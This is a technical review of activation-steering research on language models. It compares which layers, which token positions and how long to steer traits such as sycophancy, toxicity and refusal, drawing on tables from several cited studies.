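1. Convert the prompt into a vector with a text-embedding model. From that vector, predict a ranking of the layers and which answer, Yes or No, matches the trait.
2. Steer the top-ranked layer in a short test pass. Record the gain in the predicted answer's probability and the combined probability of Yes and No.
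3. Add the next layer in the ranking and repeat.
4. Stop when a new layer adds less than 0.1 points, or when the combined probability falls below 30% or drops by more than 30 points at once. The limit is five layers, or three if the unsteered model gave the predicted answer a probability below 50%.
5. Steer with the number of layers that gave the largest gain, ignoring any step at which the combined probability triggered the stop.

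The gate used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Across all test prompts, it gained 8.9 points, compared with 8.6 for always using three predicted layers, and reduced severe failures from five to three. In Llama, it reduced the average increase in perplexity from 9.4 to 5.6. For the fragile pair, however, it also cut the gain from 15.9 points to 10.6.

Before the gate was applied, steering three predicted layers recovered an average of 93% of the best possible three-layer gain in Llama and 65% in Aya, on prompts with room to improve. The Aya figure is uncertain because the unsteered model was already above 99% on 80% of the prompts, which left only eight to test for one trait.

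The gate uses only the probabilities of Yes and No and doesn't check the text it is meant to protect. In a simulation on the recorded results, a rule that measured the perplexity of the generated text at each step gained 9.1 points with no severe failures. That rule requires the model to write an explanation for every number of layers tried, but I think it is better for free-form traits, which have no Yes or No to check.

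### Steering every layer at once

The total push matters even more when steering all 32 layers. In Llama, doing so at full strength lowered the average probability of the trait-matching answer from 78% to 51%, about the same as guessing, and the explanations collapsed for several traits. Scaling each addition by 1/√32 instead raised the average by 9 points, slightly more than the 8 points from the best fixed single layer, and required no search for a good layer. But it reduced fluency more, raising perplexity by an average of 5.2 compared with about 1.3 for the single layer. In Aya, steering all the layers changed almost nothing at either strength.

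Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found a similar contrast for sycophancy in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. When they steered every layer with raw weights, the pushes compounded until the models repeated a single token. With rescaled weights, all-layer steering beat single-layer steering in every model, with some loss of coherence. Steering all layers can therefore work, but only if each addition is scaled far down.

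### When several layers do more than raise the dose

Steering several layers should help most when their vectors point in different directions, or when later layers turn a single push away from its target. Zhao's falling cosines suggest that the second happens, and adding some of the push again at a higher layer could correct it. Neither reason applies much when an operator adds nearly parallel vectors to neighbouring layers at full strength. That is close to raising α at one layer, which is simpler and worth trying first.

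Zhao added a vector for concise speech either at the middle layer, with a strength of 0.7, or at several layers, with the same total strength divided among them. Answers averaged 199 characters without steering, 177 with single-layer steering, and 160 with the strength divided. Part of the extra shortening could be damage, since very strong steering also shortens answers by breaking them, down to 42 characters at a strength of 1.5. Zhao ran no standard ability tests to check for this. In a second model, Qwen3-0.6B, steering didn't significantly change answer length.

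The two-layer split in *Activation-Space Personality Steering* nearly doubled control in Llama-3-8B. It also keeps the total push constant, because it uses the same direction for both layers. Together with Zhao's result, this makes me think spreading a fixed push has some benefit, though neither experiment measures how much.

Larger gains come from editing the model's weights, which isn't steering in the strict sense. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) convert each layer's steering vector into a small change to the weights that produce its attention output, so that the layer itself adds the trait direction to its output. They edit 6 to 17 neighbouring layers and compare this with ordinary steering at one layer. For each method, they report the setting with the highest trait score among those with coherence of at least 70.

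| Model | Trait | Edited layers | Trait score, one steered layer | Trait score, edited layers | GSM8K, one steered layer | GSM8K, edited layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | evil | 14–19 | 14 | 63 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | hallucination | 13–29 | 62 | 99 | 73.1 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophancy | 14–19 | 64 | 95 | 75.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | evil | 16–23 | 9 | 62 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
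| Qwen2.5-7B | hallucination | 12–21 | 89 | 100 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | sycophancy | 18–24 | 90 | 90 | 75.7 | 77.5 |

The edits gave much stronger traits in four of the six cases, with similar or better scores on GSM8K in most. But the edits and the steering baseline differ in the number of layers, the site, and whether the push is fixed or varies with the layer's input. The baseline may also be weaker than it needed to be. Perin and colleagues tried only five strengths per model, in steps of 0.5 for Qwen, and chose α = 1.0 for evil in Qwen. A strength between 1.0 and 1.5 might have scored well above 9 and still met the coherence limit. Editing a single layer in the same way, with the strength tuned as finely, would show how much of the gain comes from using several.

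## Is it enough to steer the prompt?

Steering four prompt tokens can make a model work a chosen subject into its answer about as well as steering every token does, while harming its arithmetic much less. The vectors were trained for those four positions, and the result holds best for short prompts. There is less evidence on traits. For three traits, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared steering the answer alone with steering the question and answer together, but they didn't test steering the prompt alone.

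An operator usually steers at one of four sets of token positions: all prompt tokens, only the last prompt token, all answer tokens, or all tokens. The first two are prompt-only steering, and the fourth is full-sequence steering.

### How a change to the prompt reaches the answer

When an operator steers only the prompt, the answer tokens never receive the vector, but above the steered layer they still attend to the altered keys and values in the KV cache. These stay the same for the whole answer, so every answer token can use them. Steering the last prompt token can also change the first word of the answer, because the model predicts that word from that position. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the effect of brief steering lasts because of the altered internal state or because of the words the model has already written.

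A system prompt that tells a model to be flattering can affect a whole answer, even though the model gets that instruction only by attending to the prompt's cached keys and values. It is uncertain whether adding one fixed vector to a few prompt tokens can produce similarly useful keys and values.

In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues let the model read the prompt, then added vectors to the cached keys and values of the last prompt token at every layer. These additions don't compound from layer to layer, because the model has already finished processing that token. Steering every answer token does compound, because each steered token changes the later tokens, which are then steered too.

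Belitsky and colleagues edited the cache to make small models reason step by step, with mixed results. In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on GSM8K.

### Equal strengths are not equal doses

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering a model tolerates at each set of positions. They were mainly studying why the same vector works on some prompts and fails on others, so they needed a sensible range of strengths for every setting. They steered towards 100 concepts drawn from text, code and mathematics, using difference-in-means vectors read at the last prompt token. For each set of positions, they looked for the smallest strength at which most answers began to break down. A judge model labelled the answers, and its labels matched a human's on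 94% of 102 examples.

| Steered positions | Gemma-2B | Llama 2 7B | Steered tokens, for a 20-token prompt and a 32-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 | 1 |
| All answer tokens | 50 | 80 | 32 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 | 52 |

These strengths are breaking points, so a safe setting would be lower. The answers were also at most 32 tokens long, and longer ones might break at lower strengths.

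Attention could explain why the last prompt token tolerates a steering strength 10 to 16 times as high as the whole prompt does. Suppose that in one attention head, an answer token gives 5% of its attention to the last prompt token and 60% to the prompt as a whole. If we ignore changes to the keys, steering the last token at strength 50 adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units of the concept to what the head reads. Steering the whole prompt at strength 5 adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 units, which is nearly the same.

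The figure for answer tokens is harder to explain. Steering 32 tokens at strength 50 adds 1,600 units in total, compared with 100 for steering the whole prompt at strength 5, yet the model breaks down at both. Perhaps disturbing the answer does less damage than disturbing the question, but Gao, Zhang and colleagues don't test this. Either way, multiplying strength by the number of steered tokens doesn't give a total that can be compared across sets of positions.

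A comparison at one fixed strength can therefore be badly misleading. At α = 3, full-sequence steering is at its breaking point in both models, while steering the last prompt token is at only 6% of its breaking point in Gemma and 4% in Llama. An experimenter would conclude that steering the last token is safe but weak, when the difference might be the dose. As with layers, the remedy is to sweep the strength separately for each set of positions and then compare the frontiers.

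### Vectors trained for four prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues trained the steering strength instead of picking it. They used AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can bring a given concept into answers to unrelated questions. One concept is "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects". The example answer to a question about the colours of Christmas compares the reds to anthocyanins, which are plant pigments.

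Each concept comes with 72 questions and example answers like this one. Bao and colleagues froze the model's weights and adjusted the direction v and the strength α together to make the example answers more likely. Their analysis of very wide models showed that the learning rates for v and α should be inversely proportional. In practice, α needed a fairly large starting value and a high learning rate. They trained vectors for layer 10 of Gemma2-2B, layer 20 of Gemma2-9B and layer 32 of Qwen2.5-32B.

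A judge model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a single low rating pulls it down sharply. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.0.

The table shows the highest overall score and the highest concept score for several sets of positions, averaged over ten concepts.

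| Steered positions | Gemma2-2B: overall, concept | Gemma2-9B: overall, concept | Qwen2.5-32B: overall, concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.65, 0.97 | 0.86, 1.17 | 0.93, 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54, 1.12 | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.88, 1.58 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.73, 0.85 | 0.94, 0.97 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.69, 0.83 | 0.77, 1.03 | 1.08, 1.24 |
| First two and last two | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.92, 1.14 | 1.16, 1.33 |
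| First four and last four | 0.69, 0.85 | 0.89, 1.09 | 1.13, 1.30 |

Steering the first two and last two tokens of the prompt gave the best overall score in all three models. Steering the whole prompt made the concept appear most strongly but gave the worst overall score, so the answers mentioned the concept but neglected the question. The concept can therefore appear strongly without any steering during the answer.

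The exact ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Bao and colleagues trained each vector with many hyperparameter settings and reported the best overall score and the best concept score separately, so the two numbers in a cell may come from different settings, and both are probably slightly too high. A lead of 0.01 over steering the last four tokens in Gemma2-2B is too small to be meaningful. The lead of 0.23 over full-sequence steering in Qwen2.5-32B is much more convincing.

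Bao and colleagues suggest why steering both ends of the prompt helps. The first tokens are mostly formatting and, apart from the very first one, get little attention, so steering them does little harm but also adds little of the concept. The last tokens come right before the answer, and steering them can greatly help or harm it. Steering the whole prompt may draw attention away from the instruction. Attention maps give these hypotheses only a little support.

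In a larger test with 500 concepts for each Gemma model and 100 for Qwen, Bao and colleagues also tried a second training objective, which trains the vector to favour an answer with the concept over a neutral one. With it, steering four prompt tokens beat full-sequence steering 0.803 to 0.769 in Gemma2-2B, 0.905 to 0.886 in Gemma2-9B and 1.102 to 0.982 in Qwen. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060, clearly better than any steering in Gemma2-9B. The worst results for prompt-only steering in Gemma2-2B were almost all for code concepts, several of which scored zero.

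They also tried Belitsky and colleagues' cache editing on ten concepts in Qwen, where it scored 0.180, compared with 0.919 for a trained full-sequence vector. The test isn't entirely fair because they didn't tune the strength of the cache edits, but the gap is large.

### What happens to ability

The strongest argument for steering only the prompt is its effect on reasoning. Bao and colleagues tested the trained vectors for 50 concepts on tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, shortened versions of MMLU and GSM8K. The table shows accuracy in percent for vectors trained with the first objective.

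| Setting | Gemma2-2B: GSM8K, MMLU | Gemma2-9B: GSM8K, MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B: GSM8K, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0, 54.0 | 93.0, 74.0 | 97.0, 74.0 |
| Concept requested in the prompt | 61.0, 53.7 | 88.6, 62.1 | 93.4, 63.8 |
| Four prompt tokens steered | 50.5, 52.9 | 68.4, 55.4 | 78.2, 58.4 |
| All tokens steered | 10.7, 41.5 | 8.6, 54.2 | 6.6, 41.1 |
| All tokens steered, half strength | 33.6, 50.8 | 75.2, 71.4 | 82.0, 62.7 |

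In Qwen, full-sequence steering cut accuracy on the arithmetic test from 97.0% to 6.6%, while prompt-only steering left it at 78.2%. The Gemma models show the same pattern. Not all of the lost accuracy reflects worse reasoning. A model steered towards programming sometimes wrote correct Python code for a problem but never stated the answer, which counted as wrong.

A case study on Gemma2-2B, using one concept and one question about baking a cake, suggests a possible mechanism. With full-sequence steering, three of the eight attention heads in the layer above the steered one almost stopped attending to the question and attended mostly to the first token of the prompt. Prompt-only steering left the attention patterns close to normal.

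The last row of the table shows that, at half strength, full-sequence steering did better than prompt-only steering on both tests in Gemma2-9B and Qwen. So the collapse to 6.6% partly reflects very high steering strength, not just the choice of tokens. It's important to know how much control remains at half strength, but Bao and colleagues measured this only under attack, with prompts that told the model to avoid the concept.

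The next table shows overall steering scores under this attack.

| Setting | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept requested in the prompt | 0.102 | 0.080 | 0.125 |
| Four prompt tokens steered | 0.427 | 0.582 | 0.707 |
| All tokens steered | 0.590 | 0.791 | 0.914 |
| All tokens steered, 80% strength | 0.304 | 0.328 | 0.665 |
| All tokens steered, half strength | 0.095 | 0.124 | 0.149 |

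At half strength, full-sequence steering lost nearly all its control. At 80% strength, it had less control than prompt-only steering in every model and also lower GSM8K accuracy (32.7% against 78.2% in Qwen). This is good evidence that prompt-only steering offers a better tradeoff between control and accuracy when the prompt opposes the concept. But full-sequence steering at full strength resisted the attack best, so an operator who cares only about overriding the user's wishes might prefer it. On ordinary prompts, full-sequence steering at half strength might retain much more control, which could reduce the advantage of steering only the prompt.

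Saving computation isn't much of a reason to choose either method. With a 20-token prompt and a 128-token answer, full-sequence steering makes 148 additions and prompt-only steering makes 4. But even full-sequence steering adds far less than a thousandth of a percent to the model's normal computation.

### Long prompts

AxBench prompts average about 13 to 21 tokens, so four steered tokens are a large share of the prompt. The tinyGSM8K prompts contain five worked examples and average about 1,000 tokens, so four tokens are 0.4% of the prompt. On these prompts, prompt-only steering brought much less of the concept into the Gemma models' answers.

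| Setting | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept requested in the prompt | 1.124 | 1.329 | 1.551 |
| Four prompt tokens steered | 0.330 | 0.506 | 1.016 |
| All tokens steered | 1.184 | 0.956 | 1.024 |

Concept scores range from 0 to 2. In Gemma2-2B, prompt-only steering lowered arithmetic accuracy from 79.0% to 50.5% while adding very little of the concept. The overall score averaged 0.362 across concepts, with a standard deviation of 0.533, so the method worked for some concepts and failed almost completely for others.

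In Qwen2.5-32B, prompt-only steering produced as much of the concept as full-sequence steering and kept the answers far more relevant. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's greater ability. But Qwen also differs from the Gemma models in family and training, so comparing these three models can't show that size is the cause. In all three models, asking for the concept in the prompt produced more of it, and better arithmetic, than prompt-only steering did.

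One plausible reason for the weakness is that a long prompt gives each answer token many more unsteered tokens to attend to, which leaves a smaller share of its attention for the four steered ones. If so, long conversation histories would cause the same problem. Raising the strength or steering more tokens might help, but Bao and colleagues didn't retrain their vectors on long prompts to test either.

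### Do these results carry over to traits?

Bao and colleagues studied subjects that a model can mention and did not test traits. They expect their method to work for traits because the difference in means already steers traits well but does poorly on AxBench concepts, which suggests that traits are easier to control. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it comes from steering the full sequence. A concept can score well if it appears in a few sentences, whereas a judge rates sycophancy or warmth over the whole answer. Steering only the prompt might therefore be enough to make a model mention a subject but too weak to change a trait.

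Most trait vectors come from the difference in means, and Bao and colleagues warn that an operator can't simply move such a vector to the prompt. Their main evidence is that prompt-only and full-sequence vectors trained for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.25, while vectors trained for the same positions with different objectives had similarities above 0.5. The prompt-only vectors were also longer, with lengths from 10 to 40, compared with mostly under 10 for the full-sequence vectors. This is what one would expect if steering fewer tokens requires a larger change to each.

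This shows that the best direction depends on the steered positions. Bao and colleagues didn't try a difference-in-means vector on the prompt, so their results don't show how badly one would do there. Turner and colleagues had already changed a model's answers by adding an untrained difference vector to the start of the prompt, so this kind of steering can work at least sometimes. The operator would need to search again for the right strength, and the breaking points above suggest trying values well beyond those that suit full-sequence steering.

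Heyman and Vandeputte provide the most relevant evidence on traits. They steered Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to be evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. To avoid comparing methods at unequal doses, they searched for the strengths that brought each method's average coherence close to 80 out of 100, then estimated its trait score at exactly 80. Steering both the question and the answer gave about the same results as steering only the answer.

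That result is compatible with the very different breaking points for answer-only and full-sequence steering, because the two may need different strengths and still reach the same frontier. The result also suggests that steering the question adds little once the answer is steered, though steering the question alone might still work well.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured how an instruction to show a trait changes the activations at each token. They took an answer written under such an instruction, ran it through the model with and without the instruction, and subtracted the activations. The differences ranged from close to zero to large, and were consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn either sycophantic or candid. Adding the same vector at every token doesn't reproduce this pattern.

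They then trained a small function to set the strength for each token from its activation. Compared with a trained vector of constant strength, this raised the average trait score at a coherence of 80 from 79.3 to 91.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 89.0 to 98.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.6 to 83.3 in Qwen2.5-7B. So steering works better when some tokens are pushed much harder than others. Steering only the prompt could in principle also vary the effect by token, since each answer token attends to the steered prompt through its own query, as it does to a written instruction. To test this for traits, researchers would need to steer the prompt alone with a persona vector, increase the strength until the output breaks down, and compare the trait and coherence scores with those from steering the answer.

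## Must steering last as long as the answer?

Steering often doesn't need to last for the whole answer. Steering only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four, can keep much of the control gained by steering the whole answer, with less harm to the model's abilities. The results are clearest for refusing harmful requests and for the format of a final answer. Brief steering also worked for politeness and positive sentiment, which are closer to traits, but so did a one-line instruction in the prompt. None of the experiments below tracked a trait through a long conversation after steering stopped.

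### Stopping after one to five tokens

Zhu and Zhu tested prefix steering on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. They compared prefixes of one and five tokens with continued steering, which starts at the same place but acts on every token of the answer. The five tasks were:

| Task | Goal | Test of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | a safe reply to a harmful request | MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU |
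| Sentiment | a positive reply to a negative text | MMLU-Pro |
| Politeness | a courteous reply to an impolite text | MMLU-Pro |
| Boxed answer | a last line with the answer in a LaTeX box | accuracy on the same mathematics problems |
| Plain answer | a last line with the answer in plain text | accuracy on the same mathematics problems |

Each steering vector was the difference between mean activations at the last prompt token, rescaled to length 1. For the first three tasks, the means came from 100 examples that showed the behaviour and 100 that didn't. Zhu and Zhu tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of the residual stream at each of nine layers, from 10% to 90% of the way up the model. They used 50 held-out examples to pick the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on the ability test. They repeated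 the tests with COAST, which turns each activation to a chosen angle with the steering vector without changing the activation's length.

Steering only a short prefix of the answer often kept much of the control that continued steering gave and did less harm to ability. Steering one token generally preserved the most ability, while steering five gave more control with some loss of ability. Continued steering was still the strongest option in some cases. In a refusal test on OLMo 3 7B with different prefix lengths, longer steering added a little control and reduced ability further.

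Some of the tasks are better evidence about traits than others. Refusal is the easiest case for brief steering. In one example, steering the last prompt token made the model start with "Sorry", and the rest of the refusal followed without further steering. The two formatting tasks test persistence better, because the model had to reason through a mathematics problem, in answers of up to 4,096 tokens, before it reached the formatted line. But the format affects only the end of an answer, whereas warmth or sycophancy should show throughout.

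Politeness and sentiment are the closest to traits, and a written instruction performed well on both, so steering had less to offer. Steering was stronger than the instruction on refusal and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that an instruction to write plain text is harder to follow because models tend to put mathematical answers in a box. The politeness judge labeled each reply as polite or not, so a reply that turned curt halfway could still have passed. These results therefore don't show how long the politeness lasted.

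The tuning rule may also have put continued steering at a disadvantage. It tests strengths spaced ten times apart, so if continued steering worked best at 0.3, the nearest options were 0.1, which is too weak, and 1, which may do too much damage. A finer search might have narrowed the gap. The limit on damage is also loose. A model that scores 50% on MMLU-Pro could drop to 40% and still qualify, while the loosest budget in Raj's protocol allowed a loss of only 5 points.

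### Trading positions for strength

A shorter prefix can make up for some of its lost control with a stronger push. Zhu and Zhu derived how much stronger it must be to have the same effect on what an attention head reads. Suppose an operator adds a vector at strength λ to several tokens, and a later token attends to each of them with weight aᵢ. Steering only token j has about the same effect if its strength is:

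β = λ × (Σ aᵢ) / aⱼ

The sum runs over all the tokens steered in the longer version. For example, suppose λ is 0.1 and the head places 40% of its attention on the steered tokens, including 10% on the last prompt token. Then β = 0.1 × 0.40 / 0.10 = 0.4. The head reads 0.04 units of the vector in both versions, which is 0.1 × 0.40 in the longer version and 0.4 × 0.10 in the shorter one.

The formula includes only what the steered tokens contribute through their values. Steering also changes their keys, which affects how much attention they get. Zhu and Zhu proved an upper bound on the remaining error that grows with the steering vector's effect on the attention scores. They tested the formula on 100 harmful requests with OLMo 3 7B, comparing a push of 0.1 on 128 tokens with a single push of varying strength. Of the strengths they tried, the one from the formula gave the closest match on average.

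No single value of β can match continued steering throughout an answer, because the attention weights change as the answer grows. If the steered tokens later receive 60% of the attention and the last prompt token only 2%, the required β rises to 0.1 × 0.60 / 0.02 = 3. Attention heads also differ in their weights, so each would need its own β. A perfect match may not be desirable anyway, since it might reproduce the damage from continued steering as well as its control over the trait. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose their strengths by experiment.

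### Why did difference-in-means vectors work here?

Zhu and Zhu read their vectors at the last prompt token and added them at that same token, so these results don't contradict the warning from Bao and colleagues that an operator can't simply move a difference-in-means vector to the prompt. That warning was based on how much the best direction changes with the steered positions, which is a reason to read a vector at the positions where it will be added.

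The targets and the scoring also differed. Bao and colleagues steered towards unrelated subjects, and their judge marked an answer down if it neglected the question. Zhu and Zhu steered towards behaviours already available to a chat model. Their politeness and sentiment judges rated only tone, so a courteous reply that ignored the request would pass. MMLU-Pro scores would reflect only some of that damage.

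These vectors act somewhat like instructions, possibly because they partly match the change an instruction makes inside the model. For 100 harmful requests, Zhu and Zhu calculated the change to the last prompt token that would best imitate the effect of a written safety instruction at the start of the answer. The difference-in-means vector pointed partly in the same direction at every layer they examined in OLMo 3 7B.

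Neither study tested adding a persona vector at the last prompt token when the vector had been averaged over answer tokens. An operator trying prefix steering for a trait should probably extract a new vector at that token and search again for the right strength.

### Fading the strength

Instead of stopping abruptly, an operator can let the strength fade. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, used this formula for the strength at step t of the answer, counting from zero:

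αₜ = α × (1 / (1 + ωt))ᵏ

Here ω sets how soon the strength falls, and k sets how steeply. Xie used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder to steer the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models towards step-by-step reasoning. At constant strength, the models often got stuck repeating a word such as "Since". When the strength faded, they wrote out their reasoning and reached correct answers more often than with a difference-in-means vector.

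The steering faded so fast that it was close to steering a single token. Xie started the 2-billion-parameter model at a strength of 600 and reports that it reached about 1 after eight or nine steps. Setting ω = 1 and k = 3 reproduces that, giving strengths of 600, 75 and 22 for the first three steps. The first step then supplies 83% of the answer's total steering. Xie kept the strength constant for tasks such as writing in lower case, where the behaviour must last until the final word. This fits the idea that brief steering suits behaviour that needs only a good start.

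Zhu and Zhu compared short prefixes with slower fades on OLMo 3 7B. In one fade, the strength decayed exponentially, falling to 37% of its initial value after 128 tokens. Over a long answer, this adds about 128 times as much steering in total as steering a single token at the initial strength. They also tried two rules that set the strength separately at each token. One used how much steering would change the next-token probabilities, and the other used a classifier's estimate of how strongly the activation already showed the behaviour. These schedules gave more control than short prefixes in several tasks, but none consistently improved both control and ability.

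### Steering a random subset of tokens

If continued steering is wasteful, skipping tokens anywhere in the answer might work as well as stopping early. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tested this by steering each token with probability p. The experiments used vectors built from sparse-autoencoder features to reduce toxicity and to induce fear or sadness in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

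In the Llama model, steering half the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxicity that came from steering all of them. Steering 70% achieved over 75% of the gain in each emotion. Perplexity and repetition rose steadily with the share of tokens steered. These figures come from one strength, chosen for steering every token. When Eshraghi and colleagues chose the best strength separately for each share, it tended to be higher for smaller shares, as expected if more strength can make up for steering fewer positions.

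They also tried steering only a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start of the sequence, and it did worse. For fear in the Llama model, steering a random half of the tokens had roughly twice the effect of the 32-token block at the same p. This comparison is unfair to steering only early tokens. The block version chose at random once per sequence whether to steer, so at p = 0.5 about half of the texts received no steering, which might explain the entire difference.

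### Choosing which tokens to steer

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for choosing which tokens to steer. Each rule could steer up to the same share of tokens, with the same direction, layer and strength, so any difference in results comes from which tokens the rules chose.

Their simpler rule reads how far each token's activation already points in the desired direction and steers the tokens that score lowest. A second rule also takes recent history into account, and steers a token with probability:

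p = p₀ + e + 0.2ē

The error e is how far the current token falls short of a target reading, and ē is a running average of that shortfall over roughly the last five tokens. The constant p₀ keeps the total within the budget, and p is limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose p₀ = 0 and the current token falls short by 0.5. Then p is 0.6 if recent tokens also fell short by 0.5 on average, and 0.4 if they exceeded the target by 0.5 on average. A lasting shortfall therefore leads to more steering than a brief one.

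To measure the damage, the researchers steered the models during their answers to 200 ordinary instructions. The table gives perplexity, then the share of three-token sequences that repeat.

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B, less toxic | Gemma 2 2B, fearful | Llama 3.1 8B, less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0, 0.01 | 23.0, 0.01 | 21.4, 0.01 |
| All | 41.2, 0.09 | 48.6, 0.12 | 36.9, 0.08 |
| Half, at random | 30.2, 0.04 | 33.1, 0.05 | 27.8, 0.04 |
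| Half, lowest readings | 24.5, 0.02 | 27.1, 0.03 | 22.8, 0.02 |
| Half, using history | 23.9, 0.01 | 25.4, 0.02 | 22.3, 0.01 |

Steering every token nearly doubled Gemma's perplexity and made its output much more repetitive. Steering only a well-chosen half of the tokens avoided most of both effects. The comparison with randomly chosen tokens is the most convincing evidence because it holds the number of steered tokens fixed. The comparison with steering every token is less convincing because steering every token might have worked better at a lower strength.

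Steering fewer tokens didn't weaken control much. With about half of the tokens steered, the rule that uses history kept 89 to 92% of the emotional shift from steering all of them. With the fewest tokens steered, the two rules produced two to three times the shift of choosing tokens at random. Most of the benefit came from the current token's reading, not the history. In a separate test on toxicity in Gemma, steering half the tokens without regard to the readings or history lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the current reading lowered it by 0.21, and adding the history lowered it by 0.24.

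Judge models also compared each steered answer with the unsteered one. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered every token of Gemma's answers away from toxicity, the steered answers won 43 to 45% of the time. When they steered only half the tokens, chosen by either rule, the steered answers won about 56% of the time. When they steered toward fear on half the tokens, the steered answers lost more often than they won under both rules. A fearful answer to an ordinary request is often worse, however well the operator chooses which tokens to steer.

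An operator reducing toxicity wants to steer only where unwanted content appears. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) train a classifier at each layer to tell unwanted text from neutral text. The classifier's output for each token, between 0 and 1, scales the steering applied to that token. They report a better trade-off between toxicity and general usefulness than with uniform steering. This method suits suppression, but an operator who wants to add warmth has no unwanted text to detect and needs a rule that finds where warmth is missing.

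### Timing a push to the word that matters

Some properties, such as verb tense, appear at a known point in a sentence, which makes timing easier to study. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered tense in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, they asked the model to repeat "It is snowing." while steering it towards the past tense.

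| Steered tokens | Llama's output |
|---|---|
| Last prompt token | It is snowing. |
| Generated token just before the verb | It was snowing. |
| First generated token of the verb | It is snowing. |
| Last token at every step of the answer | It was a day… |

Steering just before the verb worked because the model predicts the verb from the token before it. Steering throughout changed the tense but lost the subject of the sentence. Steering only the last prompt token changed nothing, so steering one token is not always enough. Stronger steering there might have worked, since that token tolerates much more of it.

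This part of the study covers only three sentences per task and is about grammar. For traits, it suggests that the best place to steer is just before a choice that expresses the trait, such as whether to agree with the user. A sycophantic answer may contain many such choices, while a sentence usually has one main verb.

### Copying the strengths of a written instruction

The strengths that Heyman and Vandeputte measured fit this picture, because an instruction to be sycophantic pushed hardest at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could go either way. Their method imitates that pattern. At each token, it computes the strength from the activation h:

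strength = max(0, w · h + b)

Training adjusts w, b and the steering direction until the steered activations match the model's activations under the instruction. If w · h + b is −0.3, the token gets no steering, and if it is 1.2, the token is steered with strength 1.2. This differs from steering the tokens with the lowest trait readings, because a token can show little of the trait and still be a poor place to steer, for instance in the middle of a fixed phrase.

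These varying strengths did better in the earlier comparison at a coherence of 80. Heyman and Vandeputte also ran a stricter test, comparing the methods at the average coherence that the written instruction reached. The table gives trait scores averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
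| Trained vector at constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength set for each token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors at constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength set for each token, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

With steering at one layer, varying the strength helped in every model, but the instruction still worked clearly better. With steering at every layer, constant strengths did about as well as varying ones, which suggests that the model can redistribute the effect of uniform steering. Heyman and Vandeputte found signs of this in Llama-3.2-3B. When they steered layer 16 uniformly, the change in the activations had begun to resemble the instruction's uneven pattern by layer 26.

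### The case for steering throughout

A trait often has to last longer than one reply. A user may argue with the model, change the subject or give an opposing instruction, and any of these could undo the effect of steering that ended long before. Unlike prefix steering, continued steering can still act at each token.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, argue that a model protected only during the first few tokens of its answer can go wrong later, so they apply their correction throughout. They cite earlier work showing that safety training mainly affects those first few tokens.

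That earlier finding supports the worry, but it also helps explain why a single steered token can produce a refusal. If refusal depends mostly on how an answer opens, steering only the opening should be enough to produce one. Honesty and compassion may depend less on the opening. Herbster and colleagues didn't test steering only a short prefix, so their results don't show whether that would have failed.

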